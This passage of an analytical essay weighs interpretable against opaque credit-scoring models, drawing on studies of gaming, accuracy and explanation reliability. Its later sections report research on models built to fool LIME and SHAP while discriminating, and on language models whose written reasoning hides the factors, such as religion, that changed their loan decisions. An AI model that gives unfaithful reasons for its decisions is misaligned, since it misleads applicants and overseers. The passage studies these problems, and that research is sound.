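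Suppose a lender simplifies its model by dropping applicants' rent records. The simpler model gives 100 applicants the same score, and the lender has enough money for only 60 loans, so it chooses among the applicants at random. Ninety percent of those with good rent records would repay, compared with 40 percent of those with poor ones. Forty of the 60 applicants in the advantaged group have good records, as do 20 of the 40 in the disadvantaged group.

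| Rule for choosing 60 people | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rent records, choose at random | 36 | 24 | 42 |
| First approve disadvantaged applicants with good records, then choose at random | 30 | 30 | 44 |
| Ignore rent records, approve only the advantaged group | 60 | 0 | 44 |
| Approve everyone with a good record | 40 | 20 | 54 |

The second rule leads to more loans being repaid and more loans going to the disadvantaged group than the first. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule of this type, there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and more equitable. Moving disadvantaged people who are better than their category's average up the ranking improves both accuracy and equity, and so does moving advantaged people who are worse than their category's average down. They show that at least one of these moves is always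 available.

The third rule illustrates their other result. Without rent records, group membership helps predict repayment, because about 73 percent of the advantaged applicants would repay and only 65 percent of the disadvantaged ones. A lender interested only in repayment would then gain by discriminating. The records remove that incentive, since people with the same record repay at the same rate whatever their group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a real case of this in a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

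The last row of the table is a problem for people who put accuracy first. The most accurate rule makes *fewer* loans to the disadvantaged group than choosing at random does. The theorem guarantees that some better rule exists, but in this example the better rule gives the disadvantaged group special treatment. If the groups were racial, the ECOA would generally forbid that. (Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the groups might instead reflect geography or schooling, which institutions often take into account.)

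The theorem is also limited to certain interpretable models. It applies to rules that drop factors and to short decision trees and lists, including lists like Rudin's for predicting rearrest. A lender could add a line for rent records to its scorecard and keep the scorecard readable. The result is a good reason to be wary of very short rules, but a much weaker reason to use a neural network.

### Gaming a published formula

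Once people know a rule, they can also change their behavior to suit it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured how much damage this does in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where many lenders make small loans based on how people use their phones. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to traits it predicted, such as income or intelligence.

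For the first few weeks, the app mostly recorded participants' phone use. It then paid them to change one behavior at a time, such as sending more texts, to find out how easily they could do it. In the last stage, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to anyone whose phone use looked like, for example, a high earner's. Some participants knew only the goal, while others also saw the payment formula and a calculator for trying out different behavior. An online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), gives an example: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

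The researchers tried a standard formula and one that they had adjusted to allow for gaming. To adjust it, they assumed that

*change in behavior = reward per action ÷ cost of changing that behavior*

The standard formula for income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. Given the estimated costs of changing behavior, 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one more call. If everyone responded identically, this would do little harm, because subtracting the same amount from everybody would correct for it. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as people at the 10th, so some gained more than others. The adjusted formula therefore relied less on behavior that was easy to fake, cutting the penalty for each text to 0.107 cents.

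The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the traits.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula increased the error by 23 percent compared with hiding it. Showing them the adjusted formula instead increased the error by only 9.3 percent over the same baseline. Both estimates are rough, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

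This loss is real, but it comes from publishing a rule and is little evidence of what is lost by making one simple. Every formula in the experiment used at most three behaviors, and none was compared with an opaque model. Texts are also unusually easy to fake. Most borrowers, by contrast, can't lower their debt-to-income ratio without paying off debt or earning more, and either would make them safer to lend to. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), makes a similar point about exams, which may lead students to study.

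Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent gaming either. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day. And Aisha isn't gaming the system when she asks the bank to correct a false figure.

### A good record and one person's complaint

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's influential 2022 defense of a right to explanation is based, according to Huang and Grote, on informed self-advocacy, which is roughly a person's ability to look after her own interests when an institution makes decisions about her. Self-advocacy requires both recourse and contestability. Greater accuracy would give her less to contest, but it wouldn't help her plan. Even if a bank never made a mistake, a rejected loan applicant would want to know what to change before applying again.

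Critics of this view, some of whom Huang and Grote cite, doubt that an interest in self-advocacy alone establishes a right. The interest is surely stronger in some cases than in others. Someone who can apply to ten other lenders needs an explanation less than someone whose only income comes from a benefits agency.

The bank also can't answer a specific complaint by citing a good average. Suppose 95 percent of its refusals are correct. Before Aisha says anything, it is reasonable to assume that hers probably is too. Once she produces payslips showing that her ratio is 31 percent, not 48, the average is no longer much use, because it describes the bank's ordinary files and hers is now known to be wrong on the figure that mattered most. The bank has to look at her case.

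### What people would get in place of reasons

This camp mainly offers independent certification of each model before a company uses it. This could prevent many wrongful refusals, including refusals of people who would never have complained. But the certificate wouldn't help Aisha show that she was one of the exceptions or work out what to do differently next time.

Audits would continue after approval. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish checking a system's credentials from regularly checking its performance, and they want the second for high-stakes decisions. Auditors could also compare a sample of files with applicants' payslips to catch typing errors that a test of the model alone might miss. But if they checked 200 of 20,000 refusals, they would have a 1 percent chance of picking Aisha's, and she could not make them look at it.

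A different problem with compensation is identifying who deserves it. To claim for a wrongful refusal, Aisha would have to show that the refusal was wrong, which requires information she isn't guaranteed under this position. A lender could instead pay everyone it refuses. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and each costs the applicant $2,000, a payment of $100 per refusal would cover the total loss, but Aisha would receive only $100 and still not have the house.

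A better offer would combine a tested model with a right for people to see and correct their own data, as in Colorado's new law, and would require the bank to rerun the model after a correction. Aisha could then get her mortgage without anyone understanding how the model works. This is probably the best reply to people who think contestability requires an interpretable model, because it addresses the kind of mistake the bank made about her.

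It is much less useful to someone whose file is accurate. If the model refuses a nurse because of her profession, all the data on her screen will be correct, and she won't know that her job was the reason.

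## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

With an interpretable model, the nurse could see that her job had counted against her, and by how much. Whether this benefit justifies using the model depends partly on how many other people the bank would misjudge by using it. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy on data about loans, rearrests, university places and donated kidneys. In some studies the interpretable model is no less accurate, but in the largest credit study below, it would wrongly refuse up to 2,500 more people in every 100,000.

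### Home-equity loans

The data from FICO's 2018 competition are usually cited as evidence that interpretable models lose no accuracy. They cover about 10,000 homeowners who applied for a credit line backed by their house, with 23 facts about each from credit bureau files. The task was to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and about half of them did.

Researchers at IBM built a credit model with only two rules, each with three conditions. *TED* (2018), a paper on teaching AI to explain its decisions, gives one of the rules, which covers people with at least 23 accounts in good standing, an outside risk score of 70 or more, and balances of no more than 63 percent of their revolving credit. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes IBM's toolkit for such models, the two rules were right about 72 percent of the time, compared with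 about 74 percent for the best model of any kind.

That would mean about 2,000 more mistakes per 100,000 applicants, in exchange for a model that fits in two sentences. The rules also sort people into only two groups, so a lender that wanted to be slightly more lenient would have no cutoff to move. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested the same rule-learning method against the additive model that Rudin's group had entered. The rules were right 71 percent of the time and the additive model 74 percent, but the rules had an AUC of only 0.621, against 0.806 for the additive model.

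Chen and colleagues also found that how they prepared the data mattered more than which model they used. They split each factor into ranges, so that an external risk score below 64 could earn different points from one between 64 and 71. They trained the same models on both the original columns and the ranges.

| Model | AUC, original columns | AUC, ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
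| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.792 |
| Additive model | not tested | 0.806 |

Logistic regression, the method behind most lenders' scorecards, multiplies each factor by a fixed weight. It can't learn that a risk score matters a lot below 70 and hardly at all above 80 unless someone first splits the score into ranges. A researcher who skipped this step would have reported a 0.011 advantage for XGBoost instead of a tie.

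These differences are small for such a small dataset. The competition data can show that interpretable models come close, but a real gap of 0.01 could easily go undetected.

### Credit bureau files and bank accounts

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) uses far more data. It covers 424,546 Americans who opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, about 2 percent of whom defaulted within a year. The data include each person's credit bureau file and records from at least one actively used checking account. Zhao and Cochran work at FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new lending technology, and JPMorgan Chase and Capital One helped fund the study.

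They compared logistic regression with XGBoost on four combinations of data.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts only | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.017 |
| Credit bureau file only | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.018 |
| Bureau file and bank accounts | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.017 |
| Commercial credit score and bank accounts | 0.870 | 0.872 | 0.002 |

XGBoost was more accurate every time, and the gap on bureau files is more than twice the 0.007 that Blattner and colleagues found with their 518-variable linear model. Poor tuning of the simpler model is unlikely to explain the gap, because Zhao and Cochran followed normal bank practice. They built five separate scorecards from the bureau data for people with different credit histories, and refined the factors by hand.

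The gap nearly disappears in the last row. A commercial score already combines the details of the bureau file, so there are far fewer patterns left for XGBoost to find. But this only partly solves the problem for applicants. Although the lender's formula would be readable, its most important input would come from a formula that the scoring company keeps secret. The lender's formula would also still be 0.015 behind the best model in the table.

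The study includes no EBM or other modern additive model, the kind Rudin would recommend. It therefore measures what a lender loses by keeping a traditional scorecard, which may be more than it would lose by insisting on legibility. The comparison also favored XGBoost, which could use any number of factors, including 1,976 built from the bank records, and had no monotonic constraints. Many banks would reduce the number of factors and add constraints before using such a model. Koklev's results on large loan portfolios suggest that the constraints alone would remove only a small part of the gap.

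### From AUC to wrongful refusals

A gap of 0.018 means little to an applicant. Zhao and Cochran also weighted their sample to resemble Americans who open new credit accounts, then simulated lenders that approve everyone whose predicted risk is below a cutoff. For each model, they report the share of all people who would be approved and the share of eventual defaulters who would be approved.

Calculating wrongful refusals from these shares requires knowing how many applicants would default. The calculation here assumes 4 percent, which fits the simulation fairly well. Raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 percent admits another 9.7 percent of all applicants and 9.6 percent of all defaulters, so the added group defaults about as often as applicants overall. If the predictions are accurate, that group's default rate is between 3 and 5 percent, so the overall rate should be roughly in that range too.

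Of 100,000 applicants, 96,000 would repay and 4,000 would not. With bureau data and a 3 percent cutoff, logistic regression approves 65,180 people, including 12.4 percent of the defaulters, or 496. The other 64,684 approved people would repay, so the lender wrongly refuses 31,316 applicants who would also have repaid. XGBoost approves 67,660 people, including 449 defaulters, and wrongly refuses 28,789. The table rounds these figures and repeats the calculation for the other cutoffs.

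| Highest risk accepted | Wrongful refusals, logistic regression | Wrongful refusals, XGBoost | Extra wrongful refusals | Extra defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (typical of mainstream lenders) | 31,300 | 28,800 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 5% | 22,000 | 20,800 | 1,200 | 130 |
| 7% (typical of subprime lenders) | 16,300 | 15,900 | 400 | 190 |

The same gap in AUC therefore deprives 2,500 people of a loan at one lender and 400 at another. At the cautious lender, most of the harm from the simpler model falls on good applicants. At the subprime lender, more of the harm comes from loans that go bad. The top row stays at about 2,500 whether the assumed default rate among applicants is 2 or 5 percent.

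All of these refusals are wrongful in the weaker sense, which includes people whom a lender with perfect estimates would also have refused as too risky. That is partly why both models produce so many. A lender that kept its scorecard but raised its cutoff from 3 to 5 percent would wrongly refuse about 9,300 fewer people but have nearly 400 more defaults. This would help far more applicants than switching to XGBoost, though a lender could do both.

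The 2,500 are not a random selection of applicants. At the 3 percent cutoff, the two bureau models approve almost the same share of people who have never had serious trouble with debt (about 91 percent). Among people with a recent serious problem, such as a bankruptcy in the past two years or a payment 60 days late in the past six months, logistic regression approves 8.5 percent and XGBoost, which is better at finding those who have recovered, approves 13.1 percent.

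The pattern is similar but milder for race. XGBoost raises approvals from 56.7 to 60.2 percent for Black and Hispanic consumers and from 69.0 to 71.5 percent for white consumers, while approving a smaller share of defaulters in both groups. So the loss of accuracy would fall more heavily on people who already have more trouble getting credit. Supporters of the strict form would have to justify that, unless a better interpretable model could approve the same people.

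### Rearrest and university places

In criminal justice, the evidence still suggests that interpretable models give up little accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a formula with two factors, age and number of previous convictions, predicted rearrest in Broward County about as well as COMPAS. The formula was right about 67 percent of the time and COMPAS about 65 percent. Like the rule list result from the same county, this mostly shows that COMPAS is a weak baseline. More usefully, they also gave a more flexible machine-learning model seven factors from the same data, and it did no better than the two-factor formula. But seven factors about a few thousand defendants is little data for a flexible model, so the result may not hold for a court system with detailed records on millions.

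In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues studied two public policy problems to see whether there was a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well people understood it. They asked people to predict what each model would do and to pick out its most important factor. They found no direct trade-off. Other findings were less favorable to Rudin, as people sometimes understood the opaque models about as well as the interpretable ones, and extra information about a model could confuse them.

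A much larger test comes from Denmark, where a quarter or more of students drop out of higher education and universities rank most applicants by their average high school grade. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) used national records to predict which students would finish their degrees, given only their school grades and the program they entered.

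| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Grade average and program | up to 0.646 |
| Logistic regression | 0.685 |
| Boosted trees | 0.685 |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 0.674 |
| Transformer (the type behind language models) | 0.696 |

Boosted trees gained nothing over logistic regression, and one of the two neural networks did worse. The other, a transformer that read each student's grades as a sequence, was better than logistic regression by 0.011. Replacing the grade average with logistic regression gained more than three times as much, so a ministry that used only models it could read would still get most of the available improvement.

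The researchers also simulated a 10 percent cut in student numbers, which Denmark had recently decided on. Among students admitted on their grades, they compared the tenth that each model would have rejected with the tenth that had the lowest grade averages. For every model, the students it would have rejected had a graduation rate at least 9.8 percentage points lower than those with the lowest grades, so even the simplest model was much better than grade averages at identifying students who would drop out.

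More data could make up for a simpler model. When the researchers added family background, applicants' ranked program choices and human assessments, the simpler models gained up to 0.012, about as much as the transformer had gained without this data. But a university couldn't lawfully use some of this information, and applicants could game their ranked choices once they knew the rankings counted. The transformer's small advantage might therefore be hard to replace in practice.

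### Medicine and the October 2026 kidney study

A 2019 review by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues covered 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for predicting diagnoses or outcomes. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the comparisons with a low risk of bias. It did better only in those with a high risk of bias, such as comparisons that tested the two methods in different ways. People who doubted the value of machine learning in medicine cited the review for years. It was a fair warning about careless studies, but the models in it are now many years old.

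*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, an October 2026 study of donated kidneys, shows which cases account for the accuracy lost by using its readable rules. In the United States, nearly 30 percent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors never reach a patient. The agency handling a kidney offers it to compatible patients in a fixed order, and the kidney deteriorates while hospitals turn it down. If a kidney seems hard to place, the agency can abandon the order and look for any hospital that will take it quickly, but this is unfair to the patients it skips.

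The researchers predict whether someone among the first 100 places on the list will accept the kidney. They treat losing time on a kidney that nobody near the top wants as twice as bad as skipping people unnecessarily. If *p* is the chance of an early acceptance,

*expected cost of keeping to the order = 1 − p*

*expected cost of leaving the order = 0.5 × p*

The two are equal when *p* is 2/3. The agency should keep to the order if *p* is higher and depart from it if *p* is lower.

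Two interpretable models estimate *p*: a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a much larger collection of trees. For each rule, the researchers used a separate group of kidneys to calculate how often hospitals had accepted those that fit the rule, with a 99 percent confidence interval. A model may decide a case only if the whole interval is on one side of 2/3.

For example, one rule in the tree covers kidneys with a very poor overall quality score and scarring in more than 20 percent of their filters. Its interval runs from about 3 to 7 percent, so the model leaves the order. Another rule covers kidneys with a good quality score but some scarred tissue between the filters. Its interval runs from 49 to 71 percent, so either decision could be right and the model abstains.

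If both models reach the same decision, or one decides and the other abstains, the system follows the rule. If both abstain or they disagree, it defers the case to a human reviewer. The researchers had no decisions from human reviewers to test, so they used XGBoost's decisions instead. They tested the system on 21,574 kidneys whose data had not been used to develop any of the models.

| What the interpretable models did | Kidneys | Rules correct | XGBoost correct | Extra cost of using the rules |
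|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both made the same decision | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% | 4.8% |
| Only the tree decided | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% | 28.0% |
| Only the rule set decided | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% | 20.0% |
| Both abstained, or they disagreed | 1,393 | deferred | 70.4% | none |

In four cases out of five, the readable rules were nearly as good as XGBoost. About two-thirds of their extra loss comes from the 14 percent of kidneys for which only one model gave a definite answer. The rest comes from the easy cases, which each add very little loss but are numerous.

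The researchers also tested a version that follows a rule only when both models agree. Its total cost is 3.1 percent above that of using XGBoost for everything, compared with 9.1 percent for the original version. But it defers 20.6 percent of kidneys instead of 6.5 percent, and both cost figures assume that the reviewers do exactly as well as XGBoost. If tired surgeons did worse, deferring more kidneys could make the results worse.

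The test set included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that were discarded. The original version would have marked 1,920 of them for fast placement, while XGBoost alone would have marked 2,079, or 159 more. Some of those extra kidneys might have spared a patient years of dialysis, although nobody knows how many of them a hospital would have accepted.

There is also some doubt about what counts as "correct", because the models learn whether hospitals accepted a kidney, not whether it would have worked. The researchers had an AI agent, based on GPT-6, compare 113 of the readable rules with the medical literature. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for review and reversing eight. Six of the eight involved donors with acute kidney injury. Hospitals often turn down these donors' kidneys, though recent studies suggest that many of the kidneys do well after a transplant. Clinicians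 have yet to confirm the agent's advice. Reversing those rules would make the system look less accurate on past data, as with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records.

A bank could copy this design by using readable rules for the clear cases and sending the rest to a loan officer. Most applicants could then check their decisions themselves, but those near the cutoff could not, even though correcting a small mistake is most likely to change their result.

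### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from unequal comparisons, in which opaque models look good against a five-variable formula and interpretable ones look good against COMPAS. The FICO data show that the result of even a fair-looking comparison can depend on whether someone spent a few days preparing the columns. A lender that wants an interpretable model has to pay people to do this preparation, but the added expense is in wages and doesn't involve wrongly refusing more applicants.

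Some outcomes are also noisier than others. The complex models gained little or nothing in predicting degrees and rearrests, which depend heavily on later events. They gained more in predicting from bureau files and in predicting kidney outcomes, where the records contain more of what determines the result. The amount of data probably matters too, since Zhao and Cochran trained their models on about 20 times as many people as there are in the whole FICO dataset. But a large dataset doesn't guarantee a large gap, since the transformer gained little on the Danish records, which are also extensive.

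The hardest problem to fix is that lenders don't learn which refused applicants would have repaid, which can make the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose a lender's old scorecard refused everyone with less than two years of credit history. If an opaque model could identify the reliable applicants in that group, a test on the lender's records would miss this advantage, and the measured gap would be too small. But the opaque model might also predict poorly for these applicants because they are unlike any in its training data. The test would miss those errors too, making the measured gap too large. The lender's records don't show which effect is bigger.

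Zhao and Cochran reduce the problem by following people across lenders. If one bank refused someone but another gave her an account, the data show whether she repaid. The data also include borrowers in every range of credit scores. But people whom every lender refused are still missing, and the estimate of 2,500 extra wrongful refusals is based on people who did get credit.

Nielsen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by testing only a stricter policy. All the students their models would turn away had enrolled, so the researchers could look up whether they graduated. A lender can do the same with current borrowers whom a new model would refuse. This doesn't help with the people it has already refused, and they are the ones who have a wrongful refusal to contest.

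## Whether the reasons given for an opaque model's decision can be trusted

In Zhao and Cochran's simulation, a cautious lender could avoid about 2,500 wrongful refusals per 100,000 applicants by switching from scorecards to XGBoost. It would still refuse about 32,000 people, and it would owe each of them the real reasons. With XGBoost, it can't find those reasons by subtracting points, as it could with a scorecard, so it has to trust a separate explanation method.

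### Different methods, different reasons

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

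The researchers then trained several kinds of model on COMPAS records and German loan applications, and explained the predictions with six common methods, including LIME and SHAP. On the COMPAS data, they compared the top five factors from each method. The lists overlapped a fair amount, but the data contain only seven factors, so any two lists of five must share at least three. The order of the factors varied much more. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, which have 20 factors, and was similar or worse for neural networks compared with logistic regression.

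Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose an applicant has missed six payments, and the model adds 15 points of risk for the first three and nothing for any after that. SHAP compares her with other applicants, so it puts missed payments near the top. A gradient method measures how the prediction responds to a tiny change in her own file. Since five or seven missed payments would give the same prediction as six, it gives them no weight. Both results are correct, but a lender that relied on the gradient method would leave out what was probably the main reason it refused her.

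Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or didn't know how to decide.

When two methods of explaining a lender's model agree, both may still be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. Agreement could therefore mean that training made the model simpler, which would be welcome, or that both methods now miss the same thing.

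### Models built to look innocent

A dishonest company could go further and hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP. These methods alter a person's file many times and record how the prediction changes. Many of the altered files don't look like any real person's, which also worried Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can treat such files differently from real ones, so it can discriminate against real people while its explanations look harmless.

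Researchers built models that decided only by race or, on German loan data, only by gender, so they knew the true reason for every decision. Standard versions of LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining a model's decisions, did not flag race or gender as important.

An examiner could catch this particular trick by comparing real applicants. Suppose a model refuses all women, and the explanation for one refusal is that her loan payments are too high for her income. The examiner could look up men with the same payments and income and find that the model approved all of them. But an applicant who sees only her own notice can't make this comparison.

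### What a factor's share leaves out

An honest lender using a correctly working method can still give reasons that are of little help in predicting how the model would treat a corrected file. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods, such as SHAP, that have two properties. First, the factors' shares must add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the person and an average prediction. Second, if the factors don't interact, each factor's share must depend on that factor alone.

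An invented example with two models that use only income shows the problem. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 14 percent.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at $38,000 | 17% | 13% |
| Risk at $40,000 (the applicant) | 15% | 15% |
| Risk at $42,000 | 13% | 17% |
| Average risk of all applicants | 10% | 10% |
| Share assigned to income | +5 points | +5 points |

If the bank recorded her income as $2,000 too low, correcting it gets her the loan under model C and raises her risk under model D. The explanation is the same for both models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for flexible models such as neural networks, someone who sees only the shares and tries to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near a given person faces a limit:

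*worst-case rate of correct "yes" answers + worst-case rate of correct "no" answers ≤ 1*

Tossing a coin also reaches 1, since it gets half of each right.

A worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice, so they also trained neural networks on real data, including credit approvals. They used explanation methods to predict whether slightly increasing a factor would raise or lower the model's prediction, then checked the answers by rerunning the models. In almost all the experiments, SHAP did little better than chance. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on data in rows and columns, but not reliably.

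One way around the problem is to restrict the model. A monotonic constraint on income would rule out model D, and with a linear model all the methods Bilodeau and colleagues tested give the right answer. The other way is to rerun the model on inputs chosen to answer the question directly. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would usually be enough to tell whether a model is sensitive to any of ten factors, provided its predictions can't change too abruptly. The bank needs only one run to find out whether the model would have approved Aisha at 31 percent.

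The theorem doesn't show that a notice based on SHAP is unlawful, since Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say which way a factor counted. The notice would be just as unhelpful if an EBM had made the decision, because either column of the table could be one of the EBM's curves. But with an EBM, a reviewer could see from the curve what effect $42,000 would have had.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of factors can be faithful, stable and complete when the factors are strongly correlated. Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on card balances and the other on the share of the credit limit in use. If the lender switches models, the ranking must either change or be wrong about one of them. The lender can avoid this by combining the two factors into one reason, as Nair and colleagues did with late payments.

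Stability is the easiest of the three to give up, because only the model that refused her matters to someone contesting a refusal. But a lender that retrains its model every few months could give the same person different reasons after each retraining, even if her file hadn't changed.

### A test of commercial tools

The most relevant evidence for lenders is more encouraging. Working with FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess tested tools from technology companies alongside free versions of SHAP and LIME in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Each tool listed four factors behind each of 3,000 hypothetical credit card refusals by an XGBoost model trained on US credit bureau files.

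Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another real applicant with nearly the same values on the four factors. If those factors explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse that person too. In the second, they changed the four factors in the applicant's favor where they could and checked whether the model then approved her. The complex models in the table are XGBoost and a neural network with hundreds of factors, and the simple one is a logistic regression with far fewer.

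| How the tool chose four factors | Similar applicant approved, complex | Similar applicant approved, simple | Approved after changes, complex | Approved after changes, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On complex models, the best SHAP tools were clearly better than choosing factors at random, while LIME was only slightly better. Small decisions about how to use a tool also mattered. Versions of SHAP that ranked factors by the size of their effect in either direction did worse on these models, which makes sense because such a list can include factors that counted in the applicant's favor.

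These results seem to conflict with those of Bilodeau and colleagues because the two studies addressed different questions. SHAP compares a person with the population, which helps show how refused applicants differ from others. It is much less useful for predicting the effect of a small change to one person's file.

A list of reasons can also pass the first test without including the one the model used. Two people with the same record of late payments probably have similar debts and credit scores too, so the model may refuse both because of those instead. The second test partly deals with this, because changing the factors that the best SHAP tools chose lowered predicted risk by more than changing the factors most closely correlated with them. But 87 percent of the applicants would still have been refused. Many of them were far above the cutoff, and when a model uses hundreds of factors,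 any four may account for little of the decision.

The best SHAP tools also disagreed with each other. When explaining the same refusal by a complex model, two of them had an average of only 1.8 of their four factors in common, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Blattner and Spiess report that much of this disagreement disappears when they group the factors into broader categories, such as credit utilization or severe delinquency. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because grouping raised the overlap on complex models only to about 2.3 of four. Nearly half the reasons in an applicant's notice could still depend on which tool her bank had bought.

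### Choosing among true reasons

A lender can also mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a bank's model rejected an applicant but would have approved her if she had either owed $4,000 less on her credit cards or held $6,000 more in a retirement account. The bank could truthfully give either reason, but if it earns interest on card debt and sells retirement accounts, it has a motive to mention only the account.

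Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this sort of abuse "explanation hacking". *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that explanations focused on what a person could change are open to it, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) raises a similar concern about the notices US lenders send. Whoever chooses which factors to disclose gains power over the applicant and may use it for other purposes. Even a well-meaning lender would find it hard to choose well, because it would have to collect more personal information to learn which changes were realistic for the applicant.

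A bank that uses an interpretable model can still choose a convenient reason to give an applicant, but an applicant who has the whole rule can find the other reasons herself. With an opaque model, a regulator could require the bank to choose an explanation method before it sees any applications and use it for everyone. That would stop the bank from picking a convenient reason case by case, though it could still pick a convenient method.

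### Reasons that language models write

A language model can write out its reasoning before it gives a decision, which seems to remove the need for a separate method of explaining the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning includes the factors that affect the decision. They gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and ran similar tests with résumés and university applications.

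To test each factor, the researchers made two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that factor. They counted how often the decision changed, and in which direction. They called a factor hidden if it shifted decisions significantly one way and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. The table shows the hidden factors in the loan test.

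| Factor that raised approvals | Models affected | Increase in approval rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A bank that copied the model's reasoning for the rejection into a notice would give the ratio as the reason and omit religion, which ECOA forbids it to consider. The model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where religion changed its decision.

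The effects are fairly small, so the stated reasons could still be right for most applicants. The altered applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although the researchers discarded 42 percent of the candidate factors to limit this. But their strict statistical tests probably missed some hidden factors. When they secretly instructed a model to favor certain applicants, their method detected 34 of the 40 planted preferences.

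Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal more of what influenced a model's decision. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which its developer trained to reason, with an ordinary model from the same family, and found the same number of hidden factors in each model's loan decisions. Race and gender came up far more often in Grok 4.1 Fast's responses than in the other models', but sometimes only to be dismissed as irrelevant. The researchers counted these dismissals as citing the factor, so their results may overstate how much Grok revealed about the basis for its decisions.

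Research from 2025 supports the same conclusion. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found that race and gender shifted hiring decisions by 6 to 12 percentage points on the same résumés, and that reasoning before deciding reduced the effect. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) asks GPT-3.5 to choose between two people in situations that invite stereotypes, and includes weak evidence about each person that could excuse a biased choice. It then compares the factors the model's explanation implies were important with those that actually influenced the choice. Real loan applications offer similar excuses, since almost every file contains something a lender could object to.

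All seven models in the 2026 study date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A bank could also point out that loan officers don't always know their own reasons. But the bank can easily test a model's stated reason by rerunning the model, and it would have trouble defending a reason it hadn't tested.

### What researchers have found inside the models

Another approach is to examine the model's internal calculations directly. For credit data, the most interesting models to examine are tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that make predictions from tables with little or no further training. A lender gives such a model the records of past borrowers and the new application, and it predicts the outcome in one step.

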